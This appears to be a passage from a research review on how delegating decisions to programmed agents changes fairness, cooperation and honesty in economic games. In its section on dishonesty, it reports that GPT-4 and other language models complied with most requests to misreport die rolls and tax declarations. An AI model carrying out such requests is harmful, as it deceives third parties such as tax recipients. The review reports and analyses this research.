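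However, seeing the offers together may not be essential. De Melo and colleagues cite an experiment by Blount and Bazerman in which people who responded to possible offers one at a time showed even more concern for fairness than people who saw every offer at once.

Another explanation is that refusing is cheap when the offer will probably never come. Suppose that accepting 2 tickets is worth 2 points to Ruth and that turning down an insult gives her 1.5 points of pride. If the offer arrives, she accepts it. When she fills in the form, she thinks there is only a one in ten chance that anybody will offer her exactly 2 tickets, so a refusal costs her an expected

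0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points.

If she feels proud only when she actually turns an offer down, her expected pride shrinks by the same proportion, to 0.15, and she still accepts. But if she gets a third of the pride simply from entering "refuse", that is worth 0.5 points immediately, and she refuses. Like the donors who enjoyed promising money for next week, she gets some satisfaction before she has to give anything up, so she refuses even though she is no fairer than before and is thinking no more abstractly.

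More generally, Chen and Schonger argue in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II* that direct play and the strategy method are equivalent if players care only about money, but may not be if a decision about one possible situation affects how a player feels in another. An experimenter could test this by telling responders how likely each offer is. If responders reject low offers because they are unlikely to lose money by doing so, they should become more willing to accept a low offer as it becomes more likely. There is no reason to expect this change if they just want their answers to be consistent.

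Neither explanation has much to do with machines. Ruth would feel the same pride, and want a sensible cut-off just as much, if she wrote her answers on a sheet of paper.

### Conflicting results for the strategy method

If the effects of programming an agent don't depend on using a machine, experiments that compare the strategy method with direct play are also evidence about programmed agents. There are many more of these experiments than studies of programmed agents, but their results conflict.

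Chen and Schonger found support for de Melo and colleagues' result. They pooled earlier ultimatum experiments and found that acceptance rates were about 20 percentage points lower under the strategy method. But only six of the strategy-method experiments reported acceptance rates. The difference fell to 10 points when Chen and Schonger gave larger studies more weight, and it was no longer significant when they weighted studies by citation count.

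Chen and Schonger also ran their own experiments, which are better evidence because they assigned people to the methods at random. Among 78 online responders, who could receive part of a 50-cent bonus, the acceptance rate was about 20 percentage points lower under the strategy method than under direct play. In a laboratory experiment in Magdeburg with 418 participants, the difference was 18 points after adjusting for the size of the offer. This adjustment matters because people using the strategy method also respond to tiny offers that direct players hardly ever receive. Every direct player who was offered 40 percent of the money accepted, but significantly fewer people accepted that offer under the strategy method.

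The wider literature is less favourable. In *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, Brandts and Charness (2011) surveyed 29 comparisons of the two methods across many kinds of game and found no difference in 16, a difference in four and mixed results in nine. They also concluded that people punish others more in direct play, according to a passage quoted in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method I*. That fits the idea that anger drives refusals, but it is the opposite of what de Melo and colleagues found. The conflict mainly concerns the ultimatum game, since a refusal in the impunity game doesn't punish anybody.

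The largest experiment found that the strategy method did not change how readily responders rejected unfair offers. *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026) reports results from more than 8,000 people on Mechanical Turk, the platform de Melo and colleagues used. Participants played either a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first or a "mini-ultimatum" game, in which the proposer has only two offers to choose from. The strategy method made responders less likely to reject fair offers, which the researchers interpret as fewer mistakes.

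According to the registration, *Strategy vs. Direct Response Method*, the experimenters also varied responders' expectations by telling them about earlier experiments in which first movers had behaved mostly selfishly or mostly unselfishly. This is a sensible precaution because, under the strategy method, responders must decide how to answer offers they may think nobody will make.

With so many participants, this is the best evidence on whether deciding before seeing the offer matters, and it suggests that it doesn't. It is weaker evidence about a form with 21 entries, because responders who answer for only two offers hardly need a general rule and can't dismiss either offer as a remote possibility. Both results could therefore be right, if de Melo and colleagues' responders refused more often mainly because they had to answer for so many offers, and not because they decided early. The simplest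 test would be to run the same game with two possible offers and with 21. Until someone does, the safer reading is that the effect of 15 to 23 points is real under some conditions but not a general consequence of choosing in advance.

### Feeling further from the other player

In the second experiment, de Melo and colleagues also asked responders eight questions about their counterpart, such as how well they could relate to that person and whether the two might become close friends. Programmers reported feeling more distant than direct players did (3.20 versus 2.70 on a scale from 1 to 7, a *d* of about 0.5).

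The programmers felt further away and still acted more fairly, if a refusal counts as concern for fairness. This contradicts the idea that distance makes people less fair, but it doesn't contradict construal level theory, in which distance leads people to think more abstractly and abstract thinking leads them to apply moral principles. De Melo and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation in their discussion. But they did not measure abstraction, so their results offer no direct support for it, and the replication in 78 laboratories casts doubt on the link between distance and abstract thinking.

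The contradiction also depends on what a refusal means. A responder who refuses 2 tickets in the ultimatum game deprives the proposer of 18. The less the responder cares about the proposer, the less this will trouble her, so it is natural for refusals to increase with distance. De Melo and colleagues cite Yu and colleagues' finding that people were more willing to accept unfair offers from friends than from strangers. The idea that distance makes people less generous is about offers, and the proposers in the first experiment did not answer the questions about distance.

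It isn't even certain that programmers felt further away. Seven of the eight questions ask about closeness, so a high score means feeling closer unless the researchers reversed the scale, which the article doesn't mention. If they did reverse it, both averages are on the "close" side of the midpoint, which would be surprising for feelings about an anonymous stranger online. If they didn't, both groups felt rather distant, as one would expect, but the programmers felt closer than the direct players. The original data would settle this, but until then the result is weak evidence.

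Distance is also a doubtful explanation for another of the team's findings. In the first experiment, proposers offered 7.27 tickets to a person and 6.34 to an agent that represented a person (*p* = .024). De Melo and colleagues attribute the lower offers to greater psychological distance. Yet responders in the second experiment felt about equally distant from human and agent counterparts (2.89 and 2.97) and were equally willing to accept unfair offers from either. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the responders were different people in a different role, but the only available measurement of distance doesn't support it.

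### Fairness or toughness

Suppose Ruth and her colleague each program an agent to divide 20 tickets, both as proposer and as responder. Ruth wants an even split, so her agent offers 10 and refuses anything below 8. Her colleague wants as much as he can get, so his agent offers 3 and also refuses anything below 8. Both agents turn down an offer of 2, so an experimenter can't tell from a refusal whether a programmer is fair or tough.

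The offers can distinguish fairness from toughness. A tough programmer would have offered less through an agent, but people in the first experiment offered more. The 2016 paper reports no sign that the agent's effect differed between the ultimatum game and the impunity game, where proposers need not fear refusal (*p* = .489). This is the best reason for calling the effect fairness, but it depends on the result with a *p*-value of .043.

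Refusals in the impunity game are also evidence against simple toughness as an explanation, because refusing can't win a better deal. Responders might be expressing principle or pride, but their refusals don't make the outcome fairer.

It would also help to know how programmers answered more reasonable offers. If they were tough, they might have refused 8 or 9 tickets, or even 10, more often than direct players would. De Melo and colleagues could compare only the answers to offers of 2 and 3, because they scripted the offers so that everyone faced the same decision, and direct players never received anything better.

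Chen and Schonger ran a trust game, where fairness and toughness lead to different choices. One player can send money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the recipient decides how much to return. Recipients who decided directly returned $1.85 for each dollar sent. Those who chose in advance, using the strategy method, returned only $0.66, so people who trusted them lost money on average. Only 47 people played as recipients, so this result is not firm either, but it suggests that people who choose in advance may keep more for themselves when they can. De Melo and colleagues mention a similar result from a game by Azaria and colleagues. People who programmed agents trusted others no more than direct players did, and took slightly more revenge.

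In de Melo and colleagues' fourth experiment, toughness seems at least as likely an explanation as fairness. The 96 participants were selling mobile phones and could earn up to 760 points, which the experimenters would convert into lottery tickets if they reached a deal. The scripted buyer made six offers, which rose from 30 points to only 140.

| | Through an agent | Directly |
|---|---|---|
| Reached a deal | 23% | 44% |
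| Average reduction in demands from first to last round | 80 points | 266 points |
| Average final demand | 484 points | 307 points |

De Melo and colleagues see this as the same concern for fairness, because the buyer's offers were so poor. But the sellers did not know what any deal was worth to the buyer, so they couldn't tell which deal would be fair to both sides. At the end, programmers were still asking for considerably more than 380 points, which is half of the seller's own maximum, while direct sellers were asking for less than that. Other researchers had already found that people program harder bargainers, but did not call it fairness.

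The two groups also saw different offers. Direct sellers learned round by round that the buyer would hardly move. Programmers answered three sample offers for each round, only one of which was as poor as the buyer's real offer. By the sixth round, the best sample was worth 405 points. A seller who has seen such an offer has good reason to hold out for more than 140, whether she is fair, tough or hopeful. To rule out this explanation, direct sellers would have to see the same samples before they began. The experiment also had no group who gave their answers in advance without an agent. The difference in deals was only just significant (*p* = .036), although the differences in demands were clearer.

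De Melo and colleagues hope that agents will make society fairer. In the 2017 paper, they argue that fewer offers will be refused in the long run, presumably because proposers will learn to make better ones. Their experiments couldn't show this, since each person played each game only once and the responders faced a script that never learned. In the short run, each extra refusal in the ultimatum game leaves both players with nothing. *How AI Will Change the Workplace*, a later article from the institute where de Melo and Gratch did this work, is less hopeful and warns that people may act less ethically when they work together through AI. The first experiment also gives reason for doubt, because proposers offered less to agents than to people, whereas a shrewd proposer should offer agents more if people program them to refuse low offers.

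## Programmed agents in social dilemmas

A person who refuses an offer in a bargaining game may care about fairness or may just be bargaining hard. Choices in social dilemmas are easier to interpret, because anyone who helps the group gives up some of their own payoff. These dilemmas have the same structure as a prisoner's dilemma, but any number of people can take part.

### Driving a car or programming it

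*Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) reports five experiments with 1,225 volunteers, mainly about cars. According to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, the first had 96 American participants, who played online in groups of four. Each participant's car had stopped, and they chose whether to turn on the air conditioning, which uses energy. Half the participants decided on the spot, and the others programmed the decision in advance. Everyone faced the choice ten times, and group members could not communicate with each other.

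To see why this is a dilemma, suppose cool air is worth 2 points to the driver who has it, and each car with its air conditioning off saves energy worth 1 point to every driver in the group. Ruth's points then depend on what the other three do.

| Other drivers who turn theirs off | Ruth turns hers on | Ruth turns hers off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| One | 3 | 2 |
| Two | 4 | 3 |
| All three | 5 | 4 |

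Ruth always gets one more point by turning hers on. But if all four drivers do that, each gets 2 points, when they could have had 4.

Programmers turned the air conditioning off significantly more often than drivers did. This was true wherever participants placed themselves on a scale from selfish to selfless, which counts against the idea that distance strengthens whatever values people already hold. But an experiment with 96 people could easily have missed a moderate difference between selfish and selfless participants.

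The other four experiments averaged about 280 participants each and had similar results. In one, participants could change their minds at any time. In another, the other players were either cooperative or competitive. Experience with these players influenced how people programmed their cars, but programmers cooperated more than drivers in both cases. Carne reports in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* that the effect also appeared in an abstract dilemma unrelated to driving. This matters because people might associate air conditioning with environmental campaigns and cooperate to look responsible.

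Gratch says in USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) that the team had expected more selfishness. A separate experiment, *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, also found that people cooperated more when they programmed an autonomous vehicle in advance. The basic finding therefore has somewhat better support than the results for programmed agents in bargaining games.

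### Less attention to the selfish reward

De Melo and colleagues think programming makes selfish short-term rewards less salient, so people pay less attention to them. In the car, Ruth mostly notices the extra point she would get by pressing the button, but when she writes a program she may think more about what happens when all four cars run their air conditioning. Pacific Standard describes a driver at a red light who reaches for the button without thinking because she is hot. That could happen on the road, but the participants were at their computers and the heat was imaginary.

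The researchers supported their explanation with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Suppose that programming lowers people's attention to short-term rewards by half a point on a seven-point scale. Suppose also that people who score one point lower cooperate 10 percentage points more often, whether they program or drive. The effect that passes through attention is then

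0.5 × 10 = 5 percentage points.

If programmers cooperate 12 points more often than drivers, something else must explain the other 7.

The second step is weaker. If the experimenters randomly assign people to program or drive, then programming causes the half-point drop in attention. But they do not randomly assign how much attention people pay to the reward, so the link between attention and cooperation is only a correlation. Cooperative people may already care less about the reward. Someone who has just given up a point may also tell herself, and then the experimenter, that it hardly mattered. Either would produce the same correlation, so a mediation analysis can show that the explanation fits the data but not that it is right. A better test would be to show the selfish payoff in large type while people write their programs. If low salience causes the extra cooperation, much of it should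 disappear.

This explanation resembles construal level theory, which the same team had suggested to explain its bargaining results, but attention can shift without any change in how abstractly people think. For example, Ruth could forget about the extra point while working out in concrete detail how much fuel four air conditioners burn.

The two accounts also make different predictions about abstract selfish goals, such as finishing with more points than anyone else. Abstract thinking should strengthen such goals, but there is no reason to expect that making the immediate reward less noticeable would. Salience is the more plausible explanation because it doesn't depend on the link between distance and abstraction, which largely failed to replicate. It also differs from present bias because it concerns how noticeable a reward is, not when it arrives.

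Programmers still cooperated more than drivers in the experiment where people could change their minds, so being locked in can't be the whole reason that programming increases cooperation. But inertia might have a similar effect, because a program keeps running until somebody changes it, much like a monthly donation, whereas a driver has to decide again every time.

### A shared target and a large risk

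Fernández Domingos and colleagues put more emphasis on commitment. They used the collective-risk dilemma, a game that represents problems such as climate change, where a group has to pay now to avoid a loss later. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reaches 120 units by the end, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90 percent chance that they all lose everything.

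If everybody gives 2 units in every round, the group reaches exactly 120 and each player keeps 20. A player who gives nothing keeps all 40 if the others make up the difference. If they don't, her expected payoff is 0.1 × 40 = 4.

Unlike in the air-conditioning game, the selfish choice is therefore not always the most profitable. If Ruth knows that the other five will give 100 units between them, she does best to give the missing 20, because she then keeps 20 for certain. But nobody knows at the start who will give, and everyone would prefer that somebody else did.

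The researchers compared direct play with two ways of using an agent. In the first, participants chose one of five ready-made agents, labelled only with letters. Three gave a fixed amount every round (0, 2 or 4 units). A "compensator" gave only if the other five players had put in 10 units or less in the previous round, and a "reciprocal" agent gave only if they had put in 10 or more.

In the second condition, participants customized an agent by setting its first contribution, a threshold, and how much it would give when the others' total was above, equal to or below that threshold. These settings allowed more than 800 combinations. In both conditions, participants watched their agents play and could not step in. A final set of groups each had three people and three agents.

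| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Six ready-made agents | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Six customized agents | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 11 (69%) |

These percentages come from very few groups, and the main article gives no significance test for the success rates. Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for small counts, gives a *p*-value of about 0.36 for the difference between direct play and ready-made agents. Combining both kinds of agent raises the number of delegating groups to 23, of which 20 succeeded, but the *p*-value is still about 0.20. If the true rates were 67 and 87 percent, an experiment would need about 70 groups in each condition, or more than 800 people in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

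The comparison is also weak because the groups that played directly came from a separate experiment by some of the same researchers, so the team probably didn't assign people at random to direct play or delegation. Success in direct play also varies between experiments. When Milinski and colleagues ran the game with the same level of risk, only five of their ten groups succeeded. The 2022 results are a reason to study delegation further, but they don't establish that it helps groups succeed.

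### Commitment and fear of betrayal

Fernández Domingos and colleagues think agents help in two ways. First, an agent keeps to the plan when its principal might be tempted to stop contributing and leave the rest to others. In direct play, most people gave 2 units in the first round, but fewer did so as the game went on. The researchers think many players wanted to look cooperative at first but did not keep it up.

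Second, an agent doesn't take offence. If Ruth sees another player give nothing for three rounds, she may get angry and stop giving, even though this makes her more likely to lose her own money. She may also have betrayal aversion, a dislike of being let down by another person on top of the dislike of losing money. For example, she might risk $10 on a coin toss but not on a stranger's honesty, even if the chance of losing it is the same.

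An agent with a fixed plan prevents Ruth from retaliating mid-game. But if she fears betrayal before the game begins, she should be reluctant to use an agent that will keep contributing while others free ride. A reciprocal agent would protect her better, but only 10 percent of the 48 customized agents were reciprocal. Another 31 percent always gave 2 units, 8 percent never gave anything, and 41 percent compensated in some way for what others failed to give.

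Fear and anger do not easily explain why compensating agents are popular, because these agents give more when other players give less. Fernández Domingos and colleagues call this behaviour mostly selfish, since compensating players do no more than necessary and are happy to let others contribute first. Compensating is also a sensible way to reach a target. Commitment may help simply because it makes people plan for the target at the start, whatever they feel about free riders. The team cites work by Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani in which delegation increased contributions in a related game with a target, and suggests that delegation may be particularly useful for coordination problems.

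When participants chose among ready-made agents, they picked the one that always gave 4 units and the reciprocal one more often than the researchers' model of how strategies spread through a population had predicted. They less often picked the agent that gave nothing. This suggests that they wanted their groups to succeed. But the comparison was with a model rather than with direct play, so it doesn't show that people were more generous through an agent than when they played themselves.

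A fixed rule can also fail where people would succeed. Suppose that four agents always give 2 units and a fifth never gives anything. Ruth's agent gives 2 in the first round and then 4 whenever the other five have given less than 10 between them. They give 8 in every round, so the account ends up with

10 + 9 × 12 = 118 units.

The group misses its target by 2, although Ruth's agent has spent 38 of her 40 units. In direct play, someone would probably notice the shortfall and add the last 2. If Ruth had set her agent's first contribution to 4, the group would have succeeded, but she would have nothing left while the free rider kept 40. In the experiment too, payoffs varied more with agents than in direct play.

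### A larger experiment with a second game

In a larger experiment, programmed agents often missed the target in this way. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested 460 people online in 115 groups of four (*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, 2025). Each player had 40 units, the target was 80, and a group that missed it had a 50 percent chance of losing everything.

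With the lower risk, each player can expect 0.5 × 40 = 20 units if nobody gives anything, which is the same amount each keeps if everyone gives a fair share. A group that misses the target may therefore have chosen to gamble rather than failed to coordinate.

The researchers also varied how many options people had. In some groups, players or their agents could give 0, 2 or 4 units in each round, and in others they could give any whole number from 0 to 4. People who delegated chose how their agent would respond to the others' average contribution, and could program it to switch to a second strategy once the account reached a certain level. After the first game, all the groups learned that they would play again, and those who delegated could reprogram their agents.

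In the first game, 42 of the 71 delegating groups succeeded (59 percent), compared with 37 of the 44 groups that played directly (84 percent). The difference was clearest with five options, where 91 percent of the direct groups reached the target and only about half of the delegating groups did. With three options, the difference was not significant. Delegation did not raise the success rate in either case, although the earlier experiment had suggested it would.

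Yet with three options, the delegating groups contributed an average of 91.78 units in the first game, well over the target of 80 and significantly more than the direct groups. With five options, the two kinds of group gave similar amounts. Agents contributed in a larger share of rounds than people did with both sets of options.

Groups of agents did worse because their totals varied more. If one group gives 100 units and another gives 60, their average meets the 80-unit target, but the second group misses it and the first gives 20 more than it needed. People who played directly could watch the account and adjust. Many gave more than 2 units in early rounds and less later, a pattern rare among agents. Agents were more likely to give a lot throughout the game, so their principals had more unequal payoffs.

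Terrucha and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results differ from the 2022 results. The groups were smaller, and the lower risk may have made players less emotional about selfishness. Having more options may also help people who play directly, because a selfish person can give 1 unit instead of nothing, which provokes the others less. These explanations are reasonable, but the earlier success rates may also have differed by chance. The larger experiment deserves more weight, though its result applies to a game in which giving up was as profitable on average as cooperating.

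The second game produced the most favourable evidence for delegation. Direct groups that had failed in the first game gave less in the second than those that had succeeded (*p* = .03). Among delegating groups, the first result made no significant difference to second-game contributions. People whose agents had been in a failed group also raised their contributions much more than people from successful groups.

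Terrucha and colleagues offer three possible reasons. People who delegate may see another agent's selfishness as a programming mistake, care more about the target than about punishing anyone, or be calmer because they decide in advance.

A simpler explanation is that people were correcting their errors. Delegating groups that fell short had reason to give more, and those that overshot had reason to give less. This would produce a large difference between them even if nobody's feelings about betrayal had changed. Direct groups that succeeded were usually close to the target already, so they had little to correct. Only seven direct groups failed in the first game, so the evidence that failure discourages people who play directly is also weak.

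*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, treats delegation as a form of behavioural commitment and notes that people keep aiming for the target even when they can revise their programs. But people were free to abandon the target between games, so it was more a persistent goal than a binding commitment. Neither collective-risk experiment included people who wrote down a plan without using an agent. In the ultimatum and impunity games, such a plan had about the same effect as a programmed agent, so any benefit in the collective-risk experiments may also come from deciding in advance.

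### Mistakes in the plan and mistakes in play

People also make mistakes when they play directly, and a program at least prevents them from making a new one in every round. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) examines this in a mathematical model with only simulated players, who tend to copy strategies that earn more. In the model, direct players can make a mistake in any round, players who program an agent can enter a wrong setting, and players who choose a ready-made agent can pick the wrong one.

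If each decision has a 10 percent chance of being a mistake, someone who plays ten rounds has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, chance of making none. The chance is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, for someone who programs an agent with four settings, and 90 percent for someone who makes a single choice of agent. But one wrong setting can affect many rounds, while a mistake in play directly affects only one.

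In the model, which used six players and a 90 percent risk, programming an agent led to more success than direct play at error rates below about 16 percent, and choosing a ready-made agent did so up to about 45 percent. But higher success did not always mean higher contributions. Groups with programmed agents contributed more than direct players only up to an error rate of about 10 percent, and groups with ready-made agents only up to about 18 percent.

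The weakness of this comparison is that the different kinds of mistake are not equally likely in practice. Most people can easily choose between 0, 2 and 4, but foreseeing how a threshold will work with three or five unknown agents is much harder. The simulated direct players also follow simple rules apart from their random slips, whereas real people can look at the account and correct earlier mistakes. The model leaves out this ability to adjust, which seems to have mattered more than avoiding slips in the 2025 experiment, although the risk there was lower, so the experiment does not test the model directly.

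The model also predicts that more people would delegate if they could choose a ready-made agent than if they had to program one. The questionnaire in the 2022 experiment suggests the opposite. Most participants in both conditions said they would rather play for themselves next time, but more of those who had customized an agent were willing to use one again. The model includes only payoffs, and people may also value some control over what their agent does.

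### Groups of people and agents

Even if agents help when everyone uses them, they may not help when only some people do. In the mixed groups of the 2022 experiment, the researchers used customized agents from groups that had succeeded, hoping they would encourage the human players to cooperate. The success rate was almost the same as in direct play. People in successful mixed groups gave 4 units more often after the second round than people in successful human groups, but they also more often gave nothing.

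People tended to think badly of the agents when their group failed. Five mixed groups failed, and 12 of the 15 people in them believed that the humans had contributed more, although the agents had given very slightly more. In the groups that succeeded, where the agents had given about 8 percent more, about half the people believed this. The researchers interpret the difference as blaming machines for failure. The finding is tentative because so few people were in failed groups.

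Such beliefs may not change how people behave. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes an experiment in which three people and one computer player contributed to a common fund. The experimenters labelled the computer player human or AI and programmed it to cooperate always, to cooperate only when others did, or to give nothing. The group's behaviour predicted people's cooperation, but the label did not. However, participants received only anonymous information about the group as a whole, so they had little chance to single out the computer player.

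Unequal payoffs could be a more serious obstacle to delegation. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* warns that high inequality may discourage people from using agents even where they would be most useful. Someone whose agent spent 38 of her 40 units supporting a free rider would have good reason to play for herself next time.

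## Instructions that ask for dishonesty or a harder bargain

A participant who programmed a car to run its air conditioning had to specify that action explicitly. With a looser instruction, a person can ask for a good result and leave the machine to get it dishonestly. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they have this freedom.

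### Four ways to report a die roll

The researchers used a standard task in which people see a die roll and report the result. They earn one cent for each point they report, so they can earn more by reporting a higher number than they saw. Everybody had the same ten rolls: 6, 6, 3, 1, 4, 5, 3, 3, 1 and 3. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, and reporting a 6 every time earned 60.

The first study had 597 American participants. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three instructed a simple program to report them. One of these groups wrote a rule for each number on the die, such as "if it is a 3, report a 3". Another chose one of three sets of examples for training the program. The last group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

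| How people reported | Honest participants | What it took to cheat fully |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% | Eight false reports |
| By writing rules | About 75% | Five false rules |
| By choosing training examples | About 50% | Choosing the set in which every report was a 6 |
| By setting a goal | About 15% | Turning the dial to "maximize profit" |

In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to use the program. About half did, whichever kind of instruction it took, and their honesty rates were very similar to those in the first study. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when they could give vague instructions. That didn't happen, so people probably weren't looking for a way to give vague instructions in order to cheat, but they cheated more when they had one.

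The 15 percent figure needs some care because the researchers counted people as honest only if they turned the dial all the way to "maximize accuracy". They counted someone who stopped one notch short as a partial cheat, which would earn about 4 cents extra if the notches were evenly spaced. A person clicking at random would choose the honest setting one time in seven, or 14 percent of the time, which is close to the observed rate.

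But if people had clicked at random, only 14 percent would have chosen "maximize profit". According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated did so to the fullest extent, which is at least 28 percent of everyone who used the dial. The main results also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories. So the dial seems to encourage cheating, even if some people who set it near the honest end did so without much intent.

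The drop in honesty from 95 to 75 percent among people who wrote rules is more puzzling, and the researchers hadn't expected it. These participants had to spell out every lie. Their list of rules worked like the strategy method, which had led responders in de Melo and colleagues' research to refuse more unfair offers, but here more people lied.

Perhaps a false rule feels less like a lie because the roll it covers may never come up. No roll in this experiment was a 2, for instance. But every group that wrote rules had a program carry them out, so the drop could be due to writing rules or to handing the task to a machine.

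### Vague instructions and distance

All three groups with a program gave their instructions in advance, for the same small sums, so deciding early or acting through a machine isn't enough to explain why they differed in honesty. Theories about choosing for others don't explain the difference either, because the principals kept the money.

Construal level theory can accommodate the dial result but gives no clear reason to expect it. Setting the dial arguably makes people think more abstractly, because "maximize profit" is a purpose, while "if it is a 1, report a 6" is a way of achieving it. If abstract thinking brings moral principles to mind, the people who set the dial should have been the most honest. But the theory also allows abstract thinking to strengthen selfish ambitions, which would fit the result.

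Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, told the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". She means that people feel less responsible for what the machine does. This moral distance is different from psychological distance.

Köbis and colleagues attribute this to people's desire to think of themselves as honest. Suppose the extra 25 cents is worth 25 points to Ruth, but she loses 40 points if she feels like a liar, so she won't write false rules. If she instead turns the dial to "maximize profit", the program decides which numbers to change, and she can tell herself that she never asked for a false report. If that makes her feel only a quarter as bad, she loses 10 points rather than 40, and she cheats.

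Vagueness and reduced responsibility can work separately, because a vague instruction hides what Ruth asked for, while any instruction, vague or clear, lets her think somebody else did it. Since all three groups had a program report for them, reduced responsibility might explain why even people who wrote rules were less honest than those who reported for themselves. Vagueness would then explain the much larger differences between the three kinds of instruction.

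The evidence for this is indirect. The researchers asked participants about guilt and responsibility but found no clear pattern in the answers. Participants also can't have been very uncertain about what they were asking for, because when a separate group saw the training examples, their most common predictions of what the program would do were correct. So if vagueness matters, this is probably because it gives people an excuse, not because they don't know what will happen.

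The instructions also differed in other ways. Someone who writes rules has to enter five lies to cheat fully, while someone using the dial only has to click once. The dial also makes profit seem like a normal goal, which may suggest that the experimenters don't mind cheating. Changing its labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" gave similar results, but neither label mentions lying. If people became much more honest when the dial ran from "report truthfully" to "report falsely for more money", that would be good evidence that vagueness matters.

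### Written instructions to people and to language models

Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 people to write instructions in their own words, one set for another person and one for a chatbot. The writers later said which numbers they had wanted each agent to report. By this measure, about 25 percent of the instructions were meant to get the agent to cheat, roughly the same as with written rules and far less than with the dial. People did not ask for significantly more cheating from the chatbot than from the person (*p* = .12).

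This result is evidence against the idea that people cheat whenever they can be vague, because people who write their own instructions can be as vague as they like. Some may have hinted at cheating without admitting it. Independent readers thought that 40 percent of the instructions asked for cheating, mainly because they saw more requests for partial cheating than the writers did. But GPT-4, a language model, classified 26 percent as requests for cheating, close to the writers' own figure. People may also be less tempted to cheat when they write instructions than when they set a dial marked "profit".

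In a further study, 695 participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35 percent of the declared amount to the Red Cross as tax. On average, they wanted a person to declare 85.0 percent of their income and a machine 82.9 percent (*p* = .001). That difference costs the Red Cross less than a cent per dollar earned. Independent readers noticed no difference between the two sets of instructions. So people may ask machines to cheat slightly more than they ask other people to, but how they give the instructions seems to matter much more.

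Köbis and colleagues recruited people to carry out the instructions and offered them a bonus for doing what the principal wanted. They also gave the same instructions to GPT-4. The agents' responses varied more than the requests did. The table shows how often each agent complied with requests to cheat fully.

| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Taxes | 26% | 61% |

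The gap remained when people received instructions meant for the machine and the machine received those meant for people, so careful wording for machines can't explain it. In the tax task, though, human agents and GPT-4 each declared all the income for 35 percent of the requests to cheat fully. They differed because people often compromised by declaring part of it (39 percent), which GPT-4 rarely did (4 percent).

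Three other language models also complied with most of these requests, and a general reminder about honesty did not reliably stop the newer ones. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the principal's instruction worked best. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so current models may comply at different rates. The finding about principals doesn't depend on the model in the same way, because the first two studies used only simple programs.

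### Less helpful and more efficient programs

Before people could instruct machines in ordinary language, computer scientists asked students to program agents to play games. Grosz, Kraus and colleagues (2004) used a game called Colored Trails in *The Influence of Social Dependencies on Decision-Making*. Four players each try to reach a goal on a board of coloured squares. They need a chip of the right colour to enter each square, and they can trade chips. Promises aren't binding, so a player who sends a chip may get nothing back.

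In one version of the game, one of the four players could reach the goal without help, while the other three each needed a chip that only this player could provide. When students played directly, 11 percent of those in the self-sufficient role neither gave nor received a chip, compared with 81 percent when agents programmed by other students from the same university played.

This didn't help the agents score well. In that version of the game, students playing directly scored an average of 142 points and the agents scored 70. Agents that the researchers had designed to be very cooperative scored 223. These scores make it hard to call the students' agents tough, since a program may fail to help because its author was selfish or because she didn't manage to write one that traded well.

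Grosz and colleagues also told about half of the programming teams that their agent's score would depend partly on how well the other players did. This did not significantly change how the teams designed their agents, although people who played directly were more helpful under such a rule. The teams mostly aimed to reach the goal with as many chips as possible. They may have concentrated on the main objective and overlooked the rest, much as advisers are thought to do. But only 11 of the 23 teams produced a usable agent, and the researchers describe this part of their work as preliminary.

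Programming can also make people better at pursuing a goal without making them more selfish. In Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon's *Can Agent Development Affect Developer's Strategy?* (2014), computer science students played alone, so there was nobody to exploit. They chose among three doors that gave an average of 6 points per click. Switching doors used up a click, and any door they didn't click shrank and eventually disappeared. People tend to waste clicks keeping all the doors open, although they would do better to settle on one. Over 50 clicks that counted for points, a player who switched ten times would lose about 60 of an expected 300 points.

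Of the 48 students who programmed an agent before they played, 65 percent never switched doors during the paid clicks, compared with 32 percent of the 31 students who only played. The agents did about as well as the students who programmed them, so the improvement seems to have come while writing the programs.

In a separate experiment, people who described their strategy in words did no better than people who just played. *Agent development as a strategy shaper* (2016) concludes that people gain from designing and programming a strategy, not merely from expressing it. That may be right, but the people who described their strategies were online workers, not computer science students. If the conclusion holds, someone who types a few sentences to a language model shouldn't expect the same benefit.

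### Lying on the principal's behalf

A principal who begins with fair intentions may change her mind after a bad experience. Mell, Lucas and Gratch (2018), in *Welcome to the Real World*, asked people to imagine that they had bought software to negotiate for them. Participants rated 17 tactics from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). They then spent up to ten minutes dividing 20 items with a computer opponent and rated the tactics again. Some opponents began by demanding nearly everything and others made fair offers, but none of them lied.

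| Tactic | Opponent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | Tough | 3.63 | 4.09 |
| Misrepresentation | Fair | 3.96 | 3.84 |
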